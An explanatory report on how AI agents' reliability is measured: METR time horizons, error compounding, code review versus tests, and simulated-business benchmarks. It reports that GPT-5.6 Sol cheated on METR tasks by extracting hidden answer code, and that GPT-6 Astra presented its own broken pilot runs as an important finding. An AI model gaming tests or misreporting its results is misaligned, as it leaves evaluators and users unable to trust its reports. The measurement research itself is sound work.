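For AI advice, each trial could compare two versions of an adviser. Researchers would record ratings at the end of the conversation, ask a week later what people had done, and measure finances, health or relationships after six months or a year. They could see which early measure best predicted the long-term differences between versions. Sigerson and colleagues found that it is often hard to find a better proxy for a long-term measure than its short-term version, which suggests trying one month's profit as a proxy for a year's profit before building anything more elaborate.

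Chance can make a useless proxy look good on such a graph. If one group happens to contain more successful owners, its ratings and its later profits will both be higher, so even trials of two identical advisers would show a relationship between ratings and profits. One remedy, described by Sigerson and colleagues, is to split each trial's participants at random, then measure the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect on the outcome in the other. The trials also have to include some advisers that turn out to be harmful. Companies tend to stop tests early when the results are bad, which leaves little evidence about whether a proxy would detect harm.

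A proxy that works for one model may still fail on the next. The platform experts generally agreed that proxies work well only among experiments of the same kind. One of them also warned that trying to move a proxy can break its link with the outcome. For example, if activity after seven days predicts activity after sixty, a company can raise seven-day activity by sending everyone a notification on day seven, with no lasting effect on sixty-day activity. Training a model on ratings also pushes a proxy up, so it can break the link between ratings and the outcome in the same way.

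In the shopping study, for example, Liang and colleagues found that first ratings were significantly correlated with true utility among people who used the chatbot trained with simulated outcomes, but found no significant correlation among those who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback. A developer who had validated the rating on the first chatbot and then used it to judge the second would have seen a slightly higher score for the second and approved it, even though it left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing.

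As with one-year forecasts, a developer may replace a model before its one-year results are known. Developers can reduce the risk of relying on an early measure that no longer predicts those results by keeping at least one early measure out of training and following a small random sample of each new model's users long enough to check the measure against their later results.

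## How AI agents' success falls with task length

An agent's measured reliability can depend heavily on how long its tasks are, even when evaluators score its work as soon as it finishes. A bookkeeping agent might get 99% of a shop's ten-minute jobs right but only half of its ten-hour jobs. METR's 50% time horizon summarizes this decline in one number. To judge what that number implies for real work, readers also need to know how steep the decline is and which tasks METR used.

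### How METR measures a time horizon

The method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) begins by timing how long tasks take people. The 170 tasks came mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out the shell script from a list of four files takes about three seconds, converting data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

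Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one expert takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that nobody had timed.

Each agent then attempts every task several times. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, and METR now uses six. Each run counts as a success or a failure. On tasks with graded scores, a run succeeds if it reaches a threshold based on human performance.

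The researchers next fit a logistic curve to each agent's results:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, and h and β are the values that best fit the agent's record. When t equals h, the probability of success is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) are (h ÷ t)^β, so if β is 1, doubling a task's length halves the odds.

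The curve also gives horizons for other success rates. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h ÷ 4^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a β of roughly 0.8 to 1.

A 50% success rate is better than it sounds, because people often fail at these tasks too. Of 558 human attempts at tasks that take a minute or more, 286 (51%) succeeded.

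By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and its o3 (2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes. The horizon of leading models doubled about every 207 days, or seven months, over that period.

### The November 2026 update

Horizons have since grown faster. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, measured on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

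METR needed new tasks because the older ones had become too easy. The older suite had grown to 228 tasks by January 2026, but only 31 of them take eight hours or longer, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours on this suite are unreliable. When an agent solves most of the longest tasks, few failures are left for estimating the task length at which its success rate falls to half. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

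With so few long tasks, a decision about a handful of runs can change the result enormously. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its horizon depended on how METR counted such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
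|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Someone who wants the work done should count cheating as failure, because a copied answer is useless for a problem nobody has solved yet. But the first row may understate what the model can do, since it might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating.

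The new suite should reduce the shortage of long tasks, but it makes another problem worse. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, most of its human completion times are estimates. (The title is generous: 27 hours is about three and a half working days.)

Errors in human timing affect the estimated horizons more than their rate of growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for failed human attempts, small numbers of attempts and guessed times. A systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If an error of that size affected the new tasks, a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

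Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because overestimating every human time by a factor of two would also double every model's horizon, without changing how quickly the horizon doubles.

Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. People who give up would often have taken the longest, so averaging only the successful times makes a task look shorter than it is for a typical expert. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest experts, long tasks would also look too short, and the horizons of the newest models would be understated the most. This bias could affect the doubling time too, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for it.

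The update also included tasks without checkable answers, where the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models show signs of progress on such work. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. But METR has too few tasks of this kind to measure how fast models are improving at them. The 27-hour figure therefore applies only to work with a checkable answer.

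### How errors compound

The simplest explanation for why success falls with length is that a longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the shop owner's agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, one wrong step ruins the job, and mistakes are independent. Its chance of completing n steps is 0.99^n:

- **10 steps:** 90%
- **69 steps:** 50%
- **100 steps:** 37%
- **500 steps:** 0.7%

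If the agent's reliability per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, it completes 100 steps 90% of the time, and its success rate doesn't fall to half until 693 steps. That improvement of less than one percentage point makes its horizon ten times longer. A test of single steps would barely detect the improvement, but a test of long jobs would show a large difference between the two agents.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that a model of this kind fits METR's data. In his version, an agent has a constant *hazard rate*, meaning that if it has not failed yet, its chance of failing in the next minute of the task is always the same. Time is measured by how long the task would take a human. An agent with a 50% horizon of h then succeeds on a task of length t with probability 0.5^(t ÷ h), so its chance of success halves with every h added to the task's length, as in radioactive decay.

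To find the length at which the agent succeeds with probability q, set 0.5^(t ÷ h) equal to q and take logarithms:

t = h × ln(q) ÷ ln(0.5)

For q = 0.8, this gives 0.223 ÷ 0.693 = 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For q = 0.99, it gives 0.01005 ÷ 0.693 = 0.0145, so the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon.

The table shows illustrative values, calculated by applying both curves to a 50% horizon of 27 hours. The last column assumes that the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, the middle of the range that Kwa and colleagues found for older models.

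| Success rate required | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 5.4 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 8 minutes |

An agent that can do half of 27-hour tasks might therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks of a few minutes. The exact figure is very uncertain. On METR's type of curve, the 99% horizon would be 16 minutes if the 80% horizon were a quarter of the 50% horizon instead of a fifth, and 4 minutes if it were a sixth.

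METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If one task in fifty has a faulty scoring program that rejects correct answers, no agent can reach 99%.

For very long tasks, the constant-hazard curve instead gives a lower success rate than METR's type of curve. On a task of 108 hours, four times the 50% horizon, the agent succeeds 6% of the time under constant hazard and 23% of the time on METR's type of curve. That difference could decide whether the task is worth attempting for someone who can easily check the result and discard failures.

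### Is the hazard rate really constant?

Several pieces of evidence suggest that success falls more gradually than a constant hazard rate implies. Under Ord's model, 80% horizons should be about a third as long as 50% horizons, but Kwa and colleagues found them to be a quarter to a sixth as long. Agents fail more often on short tasks than the model predicts from their record on long ones.

Fithian's (2026) statistical reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a larger departure from the constant-hazard model. It used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult tasks of each length were for AI, without assuming a particular shape for the relationship. Estimated difficulty rose steadily with task length except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose. Under a constant hazard rate, an agent that fails 5% of three-minute tasks should fail about 40%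 of thirty-minute ones.

This also complicates comparisons between models. Fithian points out that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When leading models had horizons between 3 and 30 minutes, progress may have looked faster partly because the longer tasks took people more time without being much harder for AI.

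The time a task takes a person can be a poor measure of how many chances an agent has to fail. According to METR, agents often write a program in one attempt, while a person would build it in stages, and agents need to look up fewer things. If a task takes a person half an hour because of the reading involved, an agent may need only a few more steps than it would for a five-minute task.

The most serious problem for the constant-hazard model is that an agent's success rate varies so much among tasks of the same length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every run of these tasks, six runs would all succeed on only 1 task in 64 and all fail on another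 1 in 64.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard rate seem to fall even if it is constant within each task. Suppose half of the shop owner's bookkeeping jobs are routine, with a 50% horizon of 100 hours for her agent, and half involve foreign tax rules, with a 50% horizon of one hour. Across both kinds, the agent succeeds on 75% of one-hour jobs, 47% of ten-hour jobs and 35% of fifty-hour jobs. Someone who extrapolated from the one-hour jobs, assuming a single constant hazard rate, would predict only 5% success on ten-hour jobs.

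The owner can learn to do the foreign tax jobs herself, but running the agent again would help her less than its success rate suggests. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on every task, a second attempt would raise the chance of at least one success to 75%. With GPT-5's pattern of results, and assuming a 50% chance on each task the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails, the chance would rise only to 58%.

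#### Recovering from errors

Many mistakes don't ruin a task, because the agent notices them and tries something else. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps completes a 100-step task 37% of the time if it repairs none of its errors, but 90% of the time if it repairs nine in ten. The hazard rate is still constant if the agent repairs errors equally well throughout the task, but it depends on unrepaired errors, so counting every mistake would make the agent look much less reliable than it is.

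Agents have become better at abandoning actions that don't work. Kwa and colleagues examined a sample of failed runs and found that a 2023 version of GPT-4 failed by repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31 runs, while OpenAI's later o1 model did so in 2 of 32. o1's most common failure was giving up too early, which it did in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The two sets are not directly comparable, because o1 solved more tasks and so failed on harder ones.

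#### Errors that lead to more errors

Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues gave language models long sequences of simple steps, with the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so the only difficulty was carrying out the steps. The models' accuracy on each step fell as the sequence went on, and it fell further when the record of earlier steps contained errors. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided it.

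If the hazard rate rises during a task, extrapolating from short tests overestimates an agent's success on longer tasks. Suppose an agent has a 0.5% chance of error on each of its first 50 steps and a 1.5% chance on each of the next 50. It completes 50 steps 78% of the time. An evaluator who assumed a constant rate would expect it to complete 100 steps 61% of the time, but it would actually do so only 37% of the time.

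An agent's errors could multiply within each task even though success declines gradually in METR's data, because differences between tasks could flatten the average curve. Success rates grouped by task length can't separate these two effects. To do that, researchers would have to record when each run went wrong and compare runs of the same task.

### What OpenAI found in its own research

Benchmarks use tasks prepared for testing. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looked instead at the work its researchers hand to agents. The first two rows of the table show the company's estimates, as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), of how often the agents succeeded with nobody stepping in. The last two rows come from a rough calculation that fits METR's type of curve through each month's two points, assuming the tasks are three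 and six hours long.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

These success rates also fall more gradually with task length than a constant hazard rate implies. If the agents succeeded on 46% of three-hour tasks, a constant hazard rate would give 0.46² = 21% on six-hour tasks, but OpenAI reported 35%. For March, it would give 5%, but the reported rate was 13%.

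Between March and October, the implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, somewhat less than the almost fourfold increase that METR's doubling time of 3.6 months would give over seven months. The implied 80% horizon hardly changed. The same four percentages could therefore support the claim that agents are improving rapidly or that they have barely improved, depending on the success rate required.

The 80% figures are much less trustworthy because they come from extrapolating a curve from tasks of several hours to tasks of about 15 minutes. A constant hazard rate that matched the 46% would put October's 80% horizon at 52 minutes, three times the curve's estimate.

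OpenAI's mix of tasks also changed over the period. The Rundown AI notes that the improvement could come from stronger models or from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. If a researcher learns that agents are bad at a certain job and stops assigning it, the success rate will rise even if the agents haven't changed.

The kind of work can matter as much as its length. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). A manager who knew only the average for two-to-four-hour tasks would underestimate the agents on training-run checks and greatly overestimate them on inference coding.

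### Are real horizons much shorter than METR's?

The writer and investor Ramez Naam thinks the benchmark figures are badly misleading about real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares them with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. According to Faisal, Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on that work is about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam calculates that estimates based on METR's chart are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

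Naam's explanation is that benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which favours tidy problems over messy ordinary work. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend.

Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with limited resources or a changing environment, than on tidier tasks of the same length, though agents were improving about as fast on both. METR says that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and that agents perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. According to Faisal, OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original suite.

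Other workplace tests have found similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Naam extrapolates the benchmark horizons from scores on Epoch's index instead of using horizons that METR measured, but this matters little. On METR's type of curve, a 50% horizon of 27 hours implies an 80% horizon of about 5.4 hours, which is still 20 times OpenAI's figure and 36 times Google's. The replies about the tasks themselves cast more doubt on the size of the gap.

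#### Task selection

A company's success rate with AI agents covers only the tasks its staff choose to delegate. The rate will understate how well agents could do across all the staff's work if researchers do the quick, familiar tasks themselves and delegate the awkward ones, and will overstate it if they delegate only tasks they expect agents to complete.

Researchers who trust a new model may also give it harder problems, which would hold down the measured horizon even as models improve. This might explain part of the slow growth that Naam describes, but the published success rates can't show how much.

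#### Impossible tasks

Some delegated tasks may be impossible for anyone. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a bug without giving it access to the right files, or to make an idea work when the idea turns out to be wrong. Naam discusses this objection in a reply to critics. The objection matters a great deal for the 80% horizon and much less for the 50% one.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two hours on tasks that can be done, and impossible tasks are then added until they make up 15% of the total at every length. To succeed on half of all tasks, the agent now has to complete 59% of the possible ones, which it can do when tasks are 6.6 hours long. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, it has to complete 94% of the possible ones, which it can do only when tasks are 24 minutes long. The 50% horizon has fallen by a third and the 80% horizon by four-fifths,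 although the agent is as capable as before.

If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon. A fixed share of impossible tasks would also hold the 80% horizon down while the 50% horizon kept growing, which is the pattern in the calculation from OpenAI's figures. Impossible tasks may not be the cause, though, because a lasting weakness at one common kind of work would produce the same pattern.

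The low success rate matters to employers whatever its cause, because failed work wastes time. But if people fail at the same tasks, replacing the agent with a person wouldn't help.

#### Comparability

The length of a task in human time also depends on who does it. METR times people who are new to the project, such as a contractor on the first day. In a small experiment with real changes to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times and were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times.

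If OpenAI's "two to four hours" is the time its own researchers would need, the same tasks might take an outsider 10 to 72 hours. The implied 50% horizon of 2.4 hours would be between 12 and 43 hours on METR's scale, a range that includes 27. OpenAI's 80% horizon of 16 minutes would become 1.3 to 4.8 hours, with the upper end not far below 5.4. Familiarity with the project could therefore explain most of Naam's gap, at least at OpenAI.

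This is only a possibility, because the factor of 5 to 18 comes from a handful of tasks in one organisation, and agents at OpenAI may have access to notes and code that METR's contractors never had. Even if it is true, it supports part of Naam's case. A manager usually compares an agent with a colleague who already knows the project, and a horizon of two or three hours is more useful for that comparison than one of 27 hours.

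Another reply is that Anthropic's agents may be far ahead of those in Naam's data, which include little or nothing from Anthropic. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own published measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. But "leading" means completing most of a task under human supervision, and Claude produced some of the ratings, so the figure can't be converted into a rate of unaided success.

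OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by paying outside experts to attempt a random sample of the delegated tasks and asking its own researchers to do the same. The outsiders' times would put the tasks on METR's scale, and comparing them with the insiders' times would show how much time familiarity saves. The tasks neither group completed would give an estimate of how many were impossible.

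## Agents' work judged after delivery and over long runs

METR's time horizons come mostly from work that a program can score as soon as the agent finishes, but some faults take longer to appear. Suppose the shop owner asks a coding agent to take 10% off orders over £50 in her online shop. Someone could score this change at three moments:

- **when the automatic tests pass, minutes later:** The tests place orders of £49 and £51, and both totals are right.
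- **when an expert reviews it, days later:** The developer who looks after the shop's code sees that the agent has written the discount rule separately into the basket, the checkout and the receipt. The developer asks for one shared rule.
- **after others have built on it, months later:** If nobody fixed the duplication, the next developer might raise the threshold to £60 in the basket and the checkout but miss the receipt. Some customers then get receipts for less than they paid.

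The agent's code is the same each time, but the verdict gets worse. The last verdict also depends partly on the next developer, because a more careful developer would have found all three copies of the rule.

### Automatic tests and expert reviewers

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, scores work at the first of these moments. It uses real problems that open-source projects have already solved, and an agent succeeds if its code passes the tests that go with the human solution.

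METR's *Research Update* (2025) looked at what such tests leave out, using 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Agents from early 2025 often wrote working code that the projects could not easily use as it stood, because it had too few tests of its own, broke formatting rules or was of poor general quality.

METR (2026) followed this with a larger comparison in March. Four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They said whether they would accept each change and, if not, whether the main reason was that it didn't do its job, broke other code or was badly written. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes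 industry test would get rejected* gives the same result as a share of the passing changes.

Some of that gap could come from fussy or inconsistent reviewers, so METR used the acceptance rate for human-written changes as a baseline. For example, if maintainers accept 80% of human-written changes and 24% of an agent's, the agent's adjusted score is 24/80, or 30%. After this adjustment, agents still scored only about half their benchmark score.

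The panel of four maintainers was small, and human contributors often revise their code after a request for changes and then have it accepted. The study therefore measures how often an agent gets a change right without a chance to revise it. That figure is relevant to a shop owner who has no developer to review the code, since her customers will use the agent's first version.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers write a project's tests to check one particular change, so a different solution that works equally well may fail them. Suppose 60 of an agent's 100 changes pass the tests, and a maintainer would accept 30 of those plus 5 of the 40 that fail. The pass rate is 25 points higher than the acceptance rate, but the test results are wrong for 35 changes, counting the 30 that pass but would be rejected and the 5 that fail but would be accepted. If these two kinds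 of error were equally common, the two rates would match, and comparing them would not reveal the errors.

OpenAI has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because they increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

### When agents extend their own code

A reviewer who objects to duplicated code is predicting that it will cause trouble later. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) tests part of that prediction by having agents extend their own code as requirements change. It contains 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages in total, with new requirements at each stage. The instructions specify what the program must do but leave its internal structure to the agent.

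The paper tracks two kinds of decay, structural erosion, which rises as the program's complexity becomes concentrated in a few places, and verbosity, which rises as the code becomes more redundant. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%, while agents continued to pass checkpoints.

Explicit instructions to write good code reduced both problems at the start by up to a third but did not slow their growth. Suppose an agent's code starts with an erosion score of 30 and gains 5 points at every stage, and instructions lower the starting score to 20. After ten stages, the score is 80 without the instructions and 70 with them, so the improvement has shrunk from one-third to one-eighth. A single-stage test would therefore greatly overestimate the instructions' benefit over a long project.

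The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded as the code in 473 open-source Python projects. The human projects also decayed less often and by smaller amounts over their recorded histories. This comparison is weaker evidence than the trend within the agents' own runs, because established open-source projects differ from benchmark exercises in size and purpose, and because badly organised projects are more likely to be abandoned before anyone studies them.

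Both measures are also proxies for what affects the shop owner, which is the time the next change takes and the faults it introduces. A long, repetitive program could be tedious for a person to edit but easy for an agent. To find out how much harm decay does, researchers have to give the code to someone else and see how well they can change it.

### Can other people maintain AI-assisted code?

*Echoes of AI* (2025) ran a randomised trial in two phases. In the first, developers completed a programming task, some with AI assistants. In the second, new developers added features to a randomly assigned solution from the first phase, without using AI. The trial measured how maintainable the code was by how quickly they made these changes.

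The researchers had published their design in advance, in *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* (Borg and colleagues, 2024). They planned to test whether newcomers would work faster on AI-assisted code and whether the result would be better. Committing to these questions beforehand made it harder for them to search through many measures for one that showed an effect.

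The trial found that any speed advantage in extending AI-assisted code, compared with code written without AI, was small and statistically unreliable. The estimate does not support the common fear that AI-assisted code slows down whoever inherits it, though a null result does not prove that the two kinds of code are equally easy to maintain.

The results of the trial and *SlopCodeBench* are compatible because they studied different ways of working. In the trial, human developers directed the assistants and could reject poor suggestions, and the code was handed over once. In *SlopCodeBench*, agents worked alone through several rounds, so small faults could accumulate.

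The trial also took place when many developers had little experience with AI, and the researchers say it may be one of the last to include a large sample of them. They excluded AI from the second phase on the grounds that people must remain able to change software by hand, whoever or whatever wrote it. That is still a good reason to run the test, but a developer who inherits code in 2026 will probably use an agent, so the test doesn't measure the effort a change usually takes.

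A more informative trial would start with several copies of the same program, have agents extend some and people extend others over ten rounds, and then give every copy to new developers, half of whom would use AI. If agent-written code slowed down only the developers without AI, its owner would depend on AI to maintain it but would not necessarily pay more for each change.

### Running a business for months of simulated time

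Researchers have built simulated businesses to test agents on decisions that, unlike most bad code, can't be undone later, such as spending money on the wrong stock. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent runs a vending machine, ordering products from suppliers and selling them to simulated customers.

Two runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet show how much results could vary. In its best run, the model ordered stock competently and worked out that it sold more at weekends, a pattern the researchers had built into the simulation. In its shortest run, which lasted 1,076 messages, it failed to stock the machine. At message 190, it searched the web for emergency contacts at a support team that didn't exist. By message 245, it had sent a notice closing the business, but the simulation continued, and at message 311 it was complaining about "unauthorized fees".

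The agent had thus given up with more than three-quarters of the run left. A final bank balance doesn't show whether an agent gave up early or traded poorly throughout, and the two problems would need different remedies. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test in which agents run vending machines at several sites, notes that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. Some recent benchmarks therefore also record progress during the run, or trace gains and losses to particular actions.

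Early results can be just as misleading, because a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long afterwards. Suppose two agents each start with £1,000 in cash and goods that they sell for £750 in the first month. One orders nothing. The other spends £900 on new stock at the end of each of the first two months and sells each batch the following month for £1,350.

| | Cash after 1 month | Cash after 3 months |
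|---|---|---|
| Agent that orders nothing | £1,750 | £1,750 |
| Agent that reorders | £850 | £2,650 |

After a month, the better manager appears to have less than half as much money as the other agent. Valuing its unsold stock at the purchase price would put both at £1,750. But £900 of goods nobody wanted would also be counted at full price under that rule, so no early balance can replace checking later whether the stock sells.

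Large differences between runs also make models hard to rank. Suppose two models' final profits each have a standard deviation of £2,000 across runs, and one model earns £500 more on average. A tester would need about 250 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With five runs of each, the ranking would depend heavily on luck. The tester would also have a 33% chance of missing a collapse that happens in one run in five.

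The average matters less to an owner with one shop, because she gets only one run. An agent that earns £10,000 in four runs out of five and nothing in the fifth averages the same as one that earns £8,000 every time, but she may be unable to survive a year without income.

Newer tests are longer and more complicated. According to *AutoVend*, *Vending-Bench 2* extends the original to a simulated year, and its "Arena" version has several agents compete, each with one vending machine. Other benchmarks cover a supermarket, or as many as four online shops that share a warehouse.

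Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in 2024, so its collapse is poor evidence about today's agents. Recent results in a different long simulation suggest rapid improvement. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game in which early card choices affect fights much later, to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. Recovering from a mistake is much easier in a game with fixed rules than in a business with real suppliers, but the result shows that delayed consequences alone no longer make the best models fail.

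### Work that needs expert judgement

Games and simulated shops still end with a clear score, but METR's November update also included work without one. Kinniment and colleagues' title describes capabilities as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

Newsroom America reports that none of the AI evaluations that models designed for METR was useful, but also that newer models are "borderline above the bar". The bar may be lower than usefulness, or the two statements may cover different designs. Either way, a count of useful designs would have stayed at zero while the designs improved, so a graded scale gives earlier warning of progress.

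In the other judgement task, models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR (2026) had also used a set of rated conceptual arguments in its September tests of Claude Opus 5.5. Once the ratings exist, a computer can compare a model's answers with them in seconds. It is harder to decide what the right ratings are. If careful people disagree about an argument, a model can lose marks for siding with the minority, and even a perfect judge would not get a perfect score.

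METR's conclusions about another model show the same difference in confidence. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 improved substantially on Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. The main evidence was a version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly, along with information from Anthropic. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's text before METR approved it. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it unlikely. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the November update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

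### Epoch AI's standard for its own employees

Epoch AI avoids some of this uncertainty by testing models on work whose quality its staff already judge every week. In October, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The researchers graded each result against a list of what they would expect from an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% meant Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

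The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the results if an employee had submitted them.

A finished report can be hard to judge. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer who checked only that the report had a clear finding would have passed it. The error would become apparent when someone looked at the individual runs, or after another team had spent a month building on the false result.

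GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 also fell short when Hong tested them in November, although they lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. But the claim that no model meets the standard needs some care, because Epoch drops tasks that AI has mastered. It removed a basic chart-making task from the October test after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that work. The removal hardly affects the average score, since adding a twelfth task with a perfect score to 11 tasks that average 65% would raise the average only to 68%. But if Epoch keeps dropping mastered tasks, "no task meets the standard" could remain true while AI takes over more of Epoch's work.

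### Is the work harder, or only the measurement?

Slow feedback could lower an agent's measured performance by making the work itself harder, because neither the agent nor the developers who train it learn quickly from mistakes. It could also lower measured performance by making the work harder to measure, because evaluators have to rely on a few experts or on an early proxy.

The maintainers reviewed the same code that the tests had scored, so their lower acceptance rate can't be due to a difference in the agents' work. The tests had left out part of what the projects needed. But models don't always do well when scoring is quick. They did worse than people on the philosophical arguments, where scoring against existing ratings is quick.

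Training probably explains some of that weakness. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, has driven much of the progress in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. Developers find reinforcement learning harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

A simulated year in a shop can pass in hours, so developers can quickly see the long-term consequences of an agent's decisions. They could train a model on thousands of these simulated years and reward it for the final profit. It may take two years to learn whether a real research direction works, and even then experts may disagree about whether it was a good choice. Results from business simulations may therefore improve quickly while providing little evidence about an agent's judgement in research.

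Researchers could separate the two effects with a fairly simple experiment. An expert would comment on the agent's first draft in a randomly chosen half of the tasks, and other experts would score all the finished work at delivery and again six months later. The figures below are invented.

| | Acceptable at delivery | Still acceptable after six months |
|---|---|---|
| No comments on the draft | 30% | 20% |
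| Comments on the draft | 55% | 45% |

Here, early comments raise the success rate by 25 points whether experts score the work at delivery or later, so the lack of feedback was making the work harder. The ten-point fall in each row is a measurement problem, because it comes from faults that experts missed at delivery. The later experts should not know the earlier scores, and two experts should score some of the work at the same time. If those two disagree on one item in five, a ten-point fall in a small study could easily be noise.

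## Which horizons safety evaluations should use

Experts can score a report again after six months, but a developer often has to decide within weeks whether a model is safe to release. Much of the evidence at that point comes from tests in which nothing went wrong. How reassuring those tests are depends on how much use they covered relative to how much the model will get.

### What a clean test record shows

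If an agent fails each independent trial with probability p, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n. Zero failures in n trials therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 3/n.

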